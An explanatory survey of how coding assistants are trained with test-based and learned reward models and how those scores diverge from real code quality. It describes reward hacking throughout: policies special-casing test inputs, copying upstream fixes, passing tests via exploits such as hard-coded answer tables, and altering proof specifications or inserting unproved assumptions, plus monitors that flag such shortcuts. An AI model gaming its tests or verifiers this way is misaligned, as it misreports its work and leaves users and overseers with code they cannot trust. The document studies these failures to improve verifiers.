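# Reward models for code quality, and whether their scores diverge from actual code quality

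## How coding assistants are trained on scores, and what code quality means

Coding assistants are large language models that write, edit and repair software. Developers first train them to predict text and code, then train them further by reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model attempts a task, a *verifier* scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is called the *reward*, and the model being trained is called the *policy*. The verifier can be a set of tests that the program has to pass, or a *reward model*, which is a second neural network trained on examples of better and worse code to score new code.

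The training algorithm raises a score that developers use as a stand-in for code quality. The two overlap a great deal, or the method would not work. Researchers disagree about how far they diverge and whether longer training makes them diverge further.

### The training loop

In a typical repair task, developers pick a bug that someone has already fixed in a public project, restore the code to its state before the fix, and give the policy the bug report. The policy reads files, runs commands, edits the code and submits a patch. The record of these steps is its *trajectory*. The policy makes several attempts from the same starting point, and the attempts differ because it picks its words partly at random. The verifier then scores each patch. The simplest method is to run tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it, and to give the patch a 1 if they pass and a 0 if they fail.

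A bare 1 or 0 leaves out whether the attempt was better than what the policy usually manages. Older methods trained another network, about as large as the policy, to predict the reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, dropped that network and used the average reward of several attempts at the same question as the yardstick. The method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has since spread to code. For attempt i with reward rᵢ, the group-relative advantage is

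Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage means that the attempt scored above its group's average. In the basic version, every token (word or word fragment) of an attempt gets the same advantage, and the update makes the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely. To keep each update small, the method removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. The loop then repeats with the updated policy. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question, while *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) used 16 attempts at each of 32 software problems per step, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a run with 16 attempts at each of 128.

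Suppose a function returns the number of days in a month but gets February wrong in leap years. The tests check February 2020 and February 2024. Of eight attempts to fix it, three repair the leap-year rule. One leaves the rule broken and adds a line that returns 29 for those two months, which programmers call special-casing the tests. The other four change the wrong thing and fail the tests.

The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.5, and since every reward lies 0.5 away from the mean, the standard deviation is 0.5 too. Each passing attempt gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each failing one gets −1. So the update reinforces the special-casing attempt exactly as strongly as the three honest repairs. (This uses the population form of the standard deviation. The sample form gives ±0.94, and *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this choice. The four passing attempts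 tie either way.)

Rare successes receive the largest advantages, and on a harder bug a shortcut may be the only success. If the special-casing attempt is the only one of eight to pass, the mean is 0.125, the standard deviation is about 0.33, and the shortcut's advantage is +2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes dividing by the standard deviation as a source of bias towards questions on which the answers vary little. Some researchers leave out the division, which weakens the signal from hard questions that only a few attempts solve. Without the division, the lone shortcut's advantage would fall to 0.875, which is still more than the 0.5 that a genuine repair would earn on the easier bug.

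When all eight attempts pass, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task, even if one patch is clean and the other seven are messy.

### The parts of code quality

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, takes four characteristics of software quality from the international standard ISO/IEC 25010: correctness, maintainability, efficiency and security. The review is a single-author preprint, and language models did much of the screening, which Kadam then checked. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) uses nearly the same list but splits efficiency into time and memory, for a total of five.

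Correctness means the program does what its users need, including on inputs nobody tried. Security means an attacker has no way to misuse the code. Time efficiency and memory efficiency describe how quickly the program runs and how little memory it uses. Readability and maintainability, which most researchers treat as one part of code quality, describe how easily the next programmer can understand and change the code.

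Automated tools can partly check correctness, efficiency and security. Tests check correctness only on the inputs that somebody thought of. When researchers expanded the tests of HumanEval, a popular set of short Python problems, 80-fold, measured pass rates fell by up to 19.3–28.9%, according to Kadam. Efficiency can be measured by running time, but one group found that this varied by 12% from run to run, compared with 0.03% for the number of processor instructions. Security is usually checked with a static analyser, a tool that reads code without running it and flags suspicious patterns, but these tools disagree. On the same generated programs, one analyser flagged between 28% and 46% and another between 9.1% and 17%. Running an attack against the program gives better evidence, but somebody has to write the attack. A program that does nothing is secure, so a security score means little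 without a correctness score.

Readability and maintainability need judgement. Tools can count things that tend to accompany bad code, such as deep nesting or unused variables ("code smells"), but the counts are weak stand-ins. Kadam cites a comparison of 787,562 pairs of human and AI-written functions in which complexity measures carried little signal once the researchers had controlled for size. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026) nevertheless finds that studies typically infer maintainability from such internal properties, without measuring the effort that later maintenance took. The practitioners in *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (2025) consistently named maintainability as their primary concern, although it is the part of quality with the weakest measures.

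Some defects take months to cause noticeable problems. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 302,600 changes that AI assistants had made to 6,299 public projects on GitHub, a site for hosting code. They ran static analysers on the code before and after each change, then checked whether each new issue remained in the project's latest version. Of the issues they could track, 22.7% remained. The share was 22.8% among issues more than nine months old, so issues did not disappear with age alone. In one popular project, an assistant used a variable it had never defined, a mistake that crashes the program whenever that line runs. The maintainer fixed it 42 days later.

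The study's findings are milder than its title suggests. About 9% of the changes introduced an issue, and the assistants removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748). In a hand-checked sample, roughly one in seven reported issues was a false alarm. However, the assistants added more issues than they removed in both correctness and security. A warning that stays in the code for nine months is only weak evidence of harm, and it doesn't measure how many hours anyone lost to it. Even that evidence takes nine months to collect, which is too long for a verifier in a training loop.

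The parts of quality also vary separately. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) profiled 65,663 Python programs from 73 models and found that models with similar test results could differ clearly in static quality, most of all in maintainability and structure. Kadam responds to this kind of finding by not combining the four characteristics into one score. A reviewer can keep them separate, but GRPO needs a single reward rᵢ for each attempt. Whoever sets up the training must therefore decide how much a security hole counts against a slow loop, or else reward only correctness. Paul and colleagues observe that developers have mostly done the latter, leaving other qualities out of reinforcement learning and other late-stage training.

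### Who or what gives the score

There are four kinds of verifier. A test suite runs the code and returns pass or fail, which makes the reward *test-driven*. A reward model learns from comparisons, usually pairs in which one piece of code is better than the other, and outputs a numerical score for new code. A *rubric judge* is a language model that scores the code against a written list of criteria, and some judges also open and use the program first. A person can also be the verifier, such as a maintainer who accepts or rejects a patch or a user who replies "no, revert it".

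In practice, these kinds of scoring overlap. In one stage of *Nemotron-Cascade 2* training, most of the repair tasks had no environment to run the code, so the developers used a large language model to grade the repairs and called it a reward model.

The scores used to train coding assistants go back about two decades, mostly outside programming. Early work on code generation borrowed BLEU and ROUGE from translation and summarization, where they count the word sequences that a text shares with a reference text. *Enhancing Code LLMs with Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (Wang, Zhangzeng and colleagues, 2024) explains that these scores fail for programs because similar wording does not reliably mean correct behaviour. Researchers therefore turned to unit tests, short checks that run a piece of code and compare its output with the expected one. According to *When Do Intrinsic Rewards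 Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), the 2022 system CodeRL trained a critic to predict whether code was functionally correct and used the prediction as a reward. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) suggested coding style and readability as future rewards. The suggestion was later put into practice with learned preference models, and by 2026 Paul and colleagues had gathered more than 350,000 pairs of better and worse code to train theirs. Meanwhile, researchers had begun applying reinforcement learning to whole repositories, which hold the files of real projects. Wei and colleagues at Meta present their February 2025 system as the first to do this at scale. Because running real projects was expensive and often impossible, they rewarded text overlap instead. A patch scored from 0 to 1 for its similarity to the one the maintainers had merged, or −1 if its format was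 wrong, so a correct fix that looked unlike the merged one earned little. Developers have since built large collections of repositories that do run, and *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, says the field widely regards test results from such repositories as the most reliable reward for these tasks.

### How a verifier can be wrong

Wang and colleagues treat a program that passes its unit tests as functionally correct. This is a reasonable shorthand unless the tests are incomplete, in which case the verifier can accept bad code (a *false positive*) or reject good code (a *false negative*). These errors do more harm in training than in evaluation because the policy learns from them. A false positive gets a positive advantage, so the policy becomes more likely to produce that code again, while a false negative makes it less likely to repeat good code.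 For example, the Qwen team found tests whose expected output contained a typo from the original code, so a policy that spelled the word correctly would fail.

*Reward hacking* means earning reward by exploiting a fault in the verifier or its environment instead of doing the task. The line that returns 29 for 2020 and 2024 is an example, because it handles only the years in the tests. A patch that makes every fourth year a leap year also passes both tests and is also wrong, since 1900 was not a leap year. But that patch is an ordinary false positive, because it implements an approximate version of the leap-year rule and the tests don't cover the years where it fails. The distinction depends on what the patch does, not on what the policy intends.

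*The Verification Horizon* classifies reward hacking as a type of false positive. This fits special-casing well, but it fits less well when an agent with internet access looks up the original fix and copies it, because the patch may be good code. The Qwen team calls this a false positive "at the behavior level", meaning that the problem is how the agent got the patch, not the patch itself. Training then reinforces looking answers up, which is useless for a bug that nobody has fixed yet. A verifier that sees only the final code cannot detect the copying.

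### Level gap and widening gap

Training raises a *proxy score*, a stand-in for actual quality. A *level gap* is the amount by which the proxy score overstates actual quality at one moment, and a *widening gap* is a level gap that grows during training. The invented figures below are for two training runs at three checkpoints, which are saved copies of the policy. Both runs have the same test results. "Good code" is the share of all attempts that a careful reviewer would accept, and the gaps are in percentage points.

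| Checkpoint | Tests passed (both runs) | Good code, run A | Gap, run A | Good code, run B | Gap, run B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 50% | 30% | 20 | 30% | 20 |
| Middle | 60% | 40% | 20 | 35% | 25 |
| Late | 70% | 50% | 20 | 25% | 45 |

Run A has only a level gap. Its test results are 20 points too high at every checkpoint, but good code rises as much as the test results do, so a developer who picks the checkpoint with the best test score picks the best checkpoint. In run B the gap widens. Between the early and middle checkpoints the code still improves, with good code rising by 5 points while the test results rise by 10. After that, good code falls while the test results keep rising, which is *overoptimization*, and a developer who goes by the tests picks the worst of the three checkpoints. A developer who sees only the test results can't distinguish the two runs.

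The two claims therefore need different evidence. Researchers can show a level gap by inspecting the code that passed from one finished model. To show a widening gap, they need at least two checkpoints from the same training run and a second measure that the model was not trained to improve. This second measure is only a proxy for actual quality. Researchers use something slower or stricter than the reward, such as hidden tests or maintainers' verdicts, and any faults in that measure affect their estimate of the gap.

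The Qwen team published a real case that resembles run B. It trained a model on repository tasks with tests as the reward, and separately used a *monitor*, a system that reads trajectories and flags shortcuts such as opening the original fix. Late in training, the raw pass rate could stay high while the *clean resolved rate*, the share of attempts that passed without a flag, dropped sharply. The measured gap depends on what the monitor counts as a shortcut. It would flag an attempt in which the model opened the original fix but then solved the bug by its own reasoning, and it would miss any shortcut it had no pattern for.

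## The view that tests are the right reward and can be repaired

The Qwen team caught its model looking up fixes but kept using tests as the reward, and there are good reasons to do so. Tests are easy to run once they exist, and a single training step can need about 2,000 verdicts, far more than human reviewers could supply. Tests are also objective, since the same patch nearly always gets the same result and personal taste doesn't affect it. The result depends on what the code does, so a policy can't raise it by adding tidy comments or making a patch look like the one the maintainers merged.

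People can also inspect tests. When a test wrongly fails a patch, an engineer can find the line responsible, run it and change it, which is not possible when a learned reward model makes the same mistake.

Training with unrepaired tests can still improve a model a lot. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model (4 billion parameters) on 3,606 tasks from R2E-Gym, a public collection of repository tasks, without changing any bug report or test. The model's success rate rose from 47.4% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. However, that benchmark also uses tests to determine success.

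### Turning a merged change into a test

*The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen team builds its tasks from pull requests, the changes that developers propose to a project. An automated pipeline takes a merged pull request that addresses a known issue and splits it into a *fix patch*, which changes the program, and a *test patch*, which changes its tests. The pipeline then packs the unfixed project into a container (an isolated environment with everything the project needs to run) and writes a script that runs the tests.

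The script must then fail with only the test patch applied, because the bug is still there, and pass with both patches applied. If either result is wrong, an agent reworks the script. In the leap-year example, this check would reject a script that tests only February 2023, since the buggy code gets that month right. But it would accept one that tests February 2020 and February 2024, even though the special-casing patch passes it.

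The check shows that the tests distinguish one broken program from one repaired program. They may still accept other wrong patches, or test things that the bug report never mentions. The Qwen team describes a task whose whole instruction was "do-while loop", but whose tests also covered two operators. In another task, the bug report was about a package that crashed on import when an optional library was missing, but the tests checked unrelated plasma physics.

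To catch such tasks, the team added an agentic judge, a language model that can explore the project, run commands and read the tests. The judge checks whether the instruction is clear enough for an engineer to attempt a fix, and whether the tests match it. Its prompt distinguishes tests that are stricter than the instruction, which cause false negatives, from tests that are more lenient, which cause false positives. The judge assesses each task several times, and the team uses the majority verdict.

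The team compared these verdicts with human annotations. The version that best judged whether tests matched instructions was also given worked examples and the *gold patch* (the fix that the maintainers merged). On clarity, it had a precision of 100% and a recall of 83.1%, so every instruction it accepted as clear was clear, but it rejected about one clear instruction in six. On matching, precision was 75.9% and recall 87.2%, so about a quarter of the tasks it accepted had tests that didn't fit. These percentages are consistent with a benchmark that has only 47 well-matched tasks. If that is the number, giving the judge the gold patch helped it recognize four more of them, and the smaller differences between versions mean little.

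Filtering with this imperfect judge still helped. The Qwen team trained one of its Turbo models with and without the filter, and the filtered run did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and about equally well on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the gain probably came from wasting fewer attempts, because bad tasks were much more common among those that a model never solved, and a policy learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. The benchmarks also grade with tests from pull requests, so the result shows that filtering improves test scores on new bugs, but it provides little evidence about the parts of quality that tests don't measure.

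### Wrong patches that pass

A judge that reads tests can overlook wrong patches that would pass them. A more direct check is to write a wrong patch on purpose and see whether it passes, as Rajan (2026) did for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*. Rajan defines an *exploit* as a patch that passes the tests but behaves differently from the gold patch, and a *hackable* task as one where an exploit passes. These definitions cover more than reward hacking, because exploits also include sincere but sloppy patches and valid fixes that behave differently from the maintainers' fix.

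A language model acting as the attacker received the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, and proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan ran them and discarded any that matched the gold patch line for line. A second model then wrote a script that ran the remaining patches and the gold patch on the same 6 to 12 inputs to compare their results. One exploit checked whether either of two particular tests was running and applied the fix only then. Another, for a bug in how the web framework Django handles binary data, always returned the text "memoryview", whatever the data contained.

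The share of hackable tasks depended heavily on which of two Anthropic models was the attacker. The figures for the newer model, Sonnet 5.5, are averages over three runs.

| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input the bug report states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the gold patch | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the gold patch | 57.8% | 21.8% |
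| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the gold patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

All three rows use the same tests, so no single number describes how hackable those tests are. The bottom row is closest to training, where the policy doesn't see the gold patch. The right-hand column is stricter because it excludes differences on inputs the bug report didn't mention. In R2E-Gym, Rajan found 2 to 4 hackable tasks among 16, a sample too small to give a useful rate.

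In the Arctic-SWE project, Liu and colleagues found a similar problem in a much larger pool. They started with 17,861 training tasks whose tests failed before the fix and passed after it. On 5,351 of them (30%), a plausible wrong patch written from the bug report alone earned the full reward.

To see what tests had rewarded in practice, beyond what these attacks show is possible, Rajan took patches from the 5,016 published trajectories that the SWE-smith project had used to fine-tune a coding agent. The project's developers had kept each trajectory because its patch passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the patches that were not identical to the reference fix, and 169 (19.4%) gave a different result from the fix on a case that the bug report described.

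That 19.4% is an upper bound on wrong fixes, because many of the differences didn't matter. A language model reviewed all 169 and judged 60 to be wrong, which is 6.9% of the 873. It called 18 unclear and 91 harmless, such as those that only changed the order or format of the output. The share rises to 10.5% if it includes every patch that either this model or a second reviewer called wrong. No person checked the verdicts. Some of the wrong fixes were serious, including a login service that no longer required an encrypted connection. The same method gave 5.4% for R2E-Gym's published trajectories and 2.3% for a set from NVIDIA.

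If these estimates are roughly right, about nine in ten rewarded patches did what the bug report asked, at least on the few inputs that Rajan's scripts tried. This is decent evidence that tests are a good reward. But the SWE-smith developers used tests only to select examples for fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning gives a model more opportunity to exploit gaps in the tests.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) report a higher error rate for the benchmark itself. They added tests for code that the existing tests didn't check, then generated plausible wrong patches and wrote more tests to catch them. The new tests strengthened the checks for 50.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The best agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. How much of that fall reflects wrong patches depends on whether the new tests are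 correct.

### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI's audits mostly found the opposite error. SWE-bench Verified was already a repaired benchmark. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, three to a problem, and kept the 500 that seemed fair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports what that review missed.

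The company took the 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details of one particular implementation. For example, the tests for a bug in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description. A correct fix that used any other name failed before the tests started. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the description didn't mention. A pull request to the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three issues in one function, but the problem description mentioned only one, so models fixed that issue and failed the tests for the other two.

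The 59.4% applies to problems that OpenAI picked because a model kept failing them. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. Nobody re-examined the other 362 problems, which may also have faults.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks, and then audited that as well. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Agents working with a researcher flagged 200 tasks as broken, and engineers, with five reviewing each task, flagged 249. The two groups disagreed most about tests that cover too little and so let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks and the agents in 4.1%. This suggests that models overlook lenient tests more often than people do, which matters for any plan to have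 them check tests at scale.

Both audits concern benchmarks, but developers build training tasks from pull requests in much the same way. If the pylint task were in a training set, a policy could earn the reward only by guessing or remembering the function's name. GPT-5.2 did something similar in OpenAI's evaluation, on a Django task whose tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for. It recalled from the release notes that Django 4.1 had introduced the parameter. Rewarding such recall would teach a policy to rely on memorized projects.

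### Repairing the tests

Adding tests to repair a lenient test suite can make it reject correct code. Rajan had a language model write tests to block known exploits, then ran each new test on the gold patch, which is the correct fix. The gold patch failed 65 (61.9%) of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, so adding those tests to a training task would have replaced a false positive with a false negative. The causes were ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong import path or an assertion that contradicted the function's documentation.

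Running a new test on the gold patch easily catches such mistakes. Asking a language model whether the test works is much less reliable. In the run without a gold-patch check, the judge rated 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only 1. Rajan's first version, from June 2026, had reported 9 of 11 tasks repaired based on such verdicts. Even with the gold-patch check, execution confirmed at most 2 of the 8 in any run, partly because a bug made those runs target the wrong exploits.

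Rajan got better results after searching further, counting 324 wrong fixes in SWE-smith's data, 290 of which now have a test that the reference fix passes and the wrong fix fails. This supports the claim that people can repair tests, as long as they run each repair. However, each test is only known to block one wrong patch, and a policy may find another.

In the Arctic-SWE project, Liu and colleagues checked whether repairing the tests produces better models. An agent audited each task by writing wrong patches and scoring them with the same program that would give rewards in training. The researchers strengthened tests that were too lenient, then compared training runs that differed only in their data. Training on the stronger tests improved results on held-out tasks, even though the model appeared to master fewer of its training tasks, as one would expect if wrong patches had been inflating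 the training score.

The benefit of repairing tests may be modest. The small model scored 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified after training on tasks that the researchers had selected and refined from three collections, compared with 62.0% after training on unrepaired R2E-Gym tasks. Both runs scored 38.3% on the original SWE-bench Pro. The repaired set also drew on more sources, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repair. Rajan cites a preregistered experiment on short Python problems in which leaky tests made a difference of only 0.20 points on held-out problems. False positives in a training set may not always do noticeable damage.

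For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Dan, Da and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging suspected faults. If an engineer rewrote an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch wrote a solution from the new text. The rewrite went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This check targets false negatives, where tests reject correct code. It seems to have worked, since Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, which leaves little room for such errors.

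False positives received less attention. The researchers recorded 34 tasks with insufficient tests. They discarded 33 and added one assertion to the other, because the engineers' job didn't include writing new tests. In one discarded task, a storage component that saved nothing and never found anything would have passed. Rajan attacked 100 of the repaired tasks and found that 23 were hackable. One exploit was a table of answers to the 16 queries in the tests. Another was a security option that blocked only the two arguments in the tests.

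Part of the reason is that a false negative shows up as a failure, which gives people a reason to investigate, while a false positive looks like a success. Cost is another obstacle. At 404 hours for 731 tasks, the 17,861 tasks in the Arctic-SWE pool would take nearly 10,000 hours of engineers' time. Automated checks are far cheaper. Rajan spent $45.88 in model fees on the scripts that compared SWE-smith's 873 patches with their reference fixes. So large-scale repair will depend mostly on models, with execution to catch their errors.

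### Proof instead of tests

Formal proof is the strictest form of the view that code should earn its reward by behaving correctly, because a proof can cover every input and tests check only some. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used formal proof to train models in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*. Each task comes with a *specification*, a formal statement of what the program must guarantee. The model writes the program and annotations to help with the proof. A *program verifier*, a tool that proves statements about code, then derives a list of *proof obligations* and tries to prove each one.

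One of their examples is a function that searches an array for a value x and returns a position i. The specification has three conditions:

- i lies between 0 and the length of the array
- if i is less than the length, the item at position i is x
- no item before position i is x

Together, these force the function to return the first position of x, or the array's length if x isn't there. The proof holds for every array, not just those a test suite checks.

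A reward of 1 for a complete proof and 0 for anything else would give most early attempts at hard tasks a 0. Ma and colleagues therefore give partial credit through an obligation ratio:

Ω = (sum of w_c × r_c) / (sum of w_c)

Here r_c is the share of obligations in category c that the program meets, and w_c is the weight of that category. When the policy writes the code itself, conditions that must hold at the end of the program have a weight of 1, and safety conditions, such as never reading past the end of an array, have a weight of 0.5. Suppose a task has three end conditions and two safety conditions, and an attempt misses one end condition. Its ratio is (1 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or about 0.78. A complete proof adds a bonus of 2. The researchers fix the list of obligations in advance, so a policy can't raise its ratio by adding easy ones.

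Without a further check, a policy could still earn the full bonus for a useless proof by changing what it has to prove. If it deletes the third condition from the search example, a function that always returns the array's length will pass. It can also insert an assumption that the program verifier accepts without proof. Ma and colleagues therefore run an *integrity audit* on every submission, which compares the specification with the original and looks for unproved assumptions. A submission with an altered specification loses the bonus and 1 point, so it scores at most 0. One with an unproved assumption loses the bonus and 3 points, so it scores at most −2, which is worse than the −1.5 for submitting nothing.

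Training with partial credit raised a 35-billion-parameter model's success rate on held-out code-writing tasks from 66.1% to 93.5% on DafnyBench, a collection of programs in a language designed for such proofs. The same training with a plain pass-or-fail reward reached 71.0%, so most of the improvement depended on partial credit. On SWE-Proof, whose tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, the model went from 56.3% to 100%. Ma and colleagues report the checkpoint that scored best on the held-out tasks, which inflates the results a little. The model's SWE-Proof percentages are also all consistent with counts out of 32, so the perfect score may be based on a few dozen programs.

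Each SWE-Proof program is also separate from the real project. It is a provable Python program that captures the behaviour needed to resolve an issue. When Ma and colleagues asked for a patch to the real repository as well, even they had to grade it with withheld tests. The share of issues resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5% when a second model, trained only on proofs, assisted the policy. Without that assistance, it went from 62.4% to 68.8%, with no reliable upward trend during training.

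### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

A proof shows only that code meets its specification, and the specification can be incomplete. If the person who wrote the search task had forgotten the third condition, the function that always returns the array's length would be provably correct. The integrity audit would find nothing wrong, because the policy hadn't changed anything.

Test suites leave out much more. The Qwen team concedes that unit tests cover "only a thin layer of intent". OpenAI explains that engineers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers, and don't mean them to define every acceptable solution. Engineers can add a missing case once somebody notices it, but some of what users and maintainers want is hard to express as a test case. The Qwen team gives the example of two patches that both pass the tests,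 though one fixes the cause of a bug and the other only hides it.

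## The view that learned reward models can score what tests miss

A patch can pass the tests but only hide a bug, which a careful reader might notice. Some researchers therefore train a reward model to score code from its text, without running it. Such a model can score code that has no tests, and can learn from examples of readable, secure or memory-efficient code as well as correct code.

Paul and colleagues make the most detailed case for this view. They point out that tests require code that runs by itself, which little real code does. Most of it depends on libraries or other parts of a project, and in languages such as Rust and Go a whole module has to compile before any of it runs. Containers solve this problem for some projects, but somebody has to build each one. Tests for correctness also don't measure other aspects of quality, and static analysers miss security holes that depend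 on how the rest of the program uses the code.

Good tests are also scarce. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with test-driven rewards on different sets of programming problems. The model averaged 37.0% on four benchmarks after training on 24,000 contest problems with verified tests, but 33.5% after training on a larger set with machine-written tests.

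Other researchers would use a learned score only as a fallback. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends that developers training models to write code from descriptions base the reward on execution whenever they can check the result. This advice doesn't cover code that nobody can run, or qualities that running it doesn't reveal.

### Fitting a score to pairs of code

Readability has no natural unit, so most code reward models learn from comparisons. The usual method comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. The reward model gives each piece of code a score r, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that the first piece is better:

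P(first is better) = sigmoid(r(first) − r(second)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as the first score pulls ahead. For each training pair, the *Bradley-Terry loss* is

−log sigmoid(r(better) − r(worse))

Early in training, a reward model might give a score of 0.4 to the honest leap-year repair and 1.2 to the patch that special-cases 2020 and 2024. The difference is −0.8, so the model gives the honest repair only a 31% chance of being better, and the loss is 1.17. Training adjusts the network to raise the first score and lower the second. If the scores later swap, the probability rises to 69% and the loss falls to 0.37. Once the honest repair leads by 3 points, the loss is about 0.05 and the pair hardly affects the network, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

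The reward model's training loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to both changes nothing, so a score of 1.2 doesn't by itself mean that the code is good. This doesn't matter for GRPO, which subtracts the group's average. But GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale of the differences. If eight passing attempts have learned scores between 1.20 and 1.21, their advantages are as large as if the same pattern of scores ran from 0 to 10. With a test-based reward, all eight would get the same score and an advantage of zero, so the policy would learn nothing from the group. With a learned reward, the policy is trained to prefer the higher-scoring attempts, even if the small differences between them are noise.

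### Five criteria and 350,000 pairs

Paul and colleagues collected pairs for each of their five parts of quality, in C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. Their main source was GitHub commits that changed a single file. They used a small classifier for each part to find likely examples, and kept commits from merged pull requests that nobody had reverted. Several language models then had to agree that the commit had one clear purpose. If a commit improved security, for example, the code after it became the better half of a security pair and the code before it became the worse half. A language model wrote an instruction that the code could answer.

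The full training set also includes pairs from programming contests and pairs in which a language model inserted a bug. The researchers trained six reward models on this set, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They added two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss. One preserves the network's ability to predict, word by word, the better code in each pair. The other discourages extreme scores by pulling the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. During training, 65% of the pairs came with a prompt that named the one criterion to judge, 20% with a prompt that listed all five, and 15% with no criteria.

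To test the models, they built a benchmark of about 8,900 pairs from later commits in other repositories. The table gives the percentage of pairs that selected models ranked correctly. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability and maintainability | Security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 73.7 | 57.9 | 40.5 | 46.4 | 49.6 |
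| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | 87.3 | 64.6 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 75.0 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4 | 61.3 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7 | 67.1 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 78.3 |
| Themis-0.6B | 77.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Themis-8B | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 |
| Themis-32B | 94.3 | 85.0 | 95.2 | 87.6 | 94.6 |

Paul and colleagues call existing models largely unusable for anything but correctness. That description fits AceCodeRM-32B, which was trained specifically on code and does no better than guessing on three criteria. It understates the ability of Athene-RM-70B, a general-purpose model that ranks about three in four readability pairs correctly. Still, even the smallest Themis model beats every existing model on the four criteria other than correctness.

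Some of this lead probably arises because the Themis models were trained on similar pairs and their competitors mostly weren't. Of the 1,499 readability pairs in the benchmark, 1,371 came from the same kind of commit mining as the training data. The labels are also indirect. A merged commit shows that a maintainer accepted a change, and the language models identified the change's purpose, but nobody measured whether the new version was easier to work with.

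Learning to judge correctness doesn't teach a model much about judging other criteria. When Paul and colleagues trained the 8B model only on correctness pairs, it ranked 90.3% of correctness pairs correctly but only 62.3% of readability pairs and 58.8% of speed pairs. Training on all five criteria gave better results on each one than training on that criterion alone.

The model is most accurate when the prompt names the criterion, but listing all five lowers the 8B model's average only slightly, from 89.8% to 88.2%. Training faces a harder problem because each pair has a label for only one criterion. The labels don't specify how much speed is worth giving up for better security, so the single score that GRPO needs would depend on whatever balance the network happened to learn.

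In earlier work on this idea, researchers in 2024 released CodeFavor, a model that picks the better of two pieces of code, and a benchmark called CodePrefBench. Themis's benchmark reuses 173 of CodePrefBench's security pairs.

A reward model used to train a policy must also judge code that the policy has shaped to score well. Paul and colleagues therefore tested their models on Aletheia-Adv, a set of correct and incorrect programs altered with tricks for fooling judges. Themis-32B, the best model, ranked 81% to 83% of these pairs correctly, depending on the language. Themis-8B ranked 72% to 75% correctly, and Skywork-Reward-V2-8B about 57%. Larger models did much better, but the Themis recipe didn't clearly help, since CodeScaler beat Themis in seven of nine comparisons between models of the same size. Paul and colleagues did not train a policy on Themis scores.

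### Replacing tests with a learned score

Zhu and colleagues trained policies on CodeScaler, though it scores only correctness. To build it, they first trained a policy on the 24,000 contest problems using ordinary tests and saved its attempts. They then paired programs that passed every test with programs that failed at least one. They also added programs that solved a different problem as further examples of bad answers.

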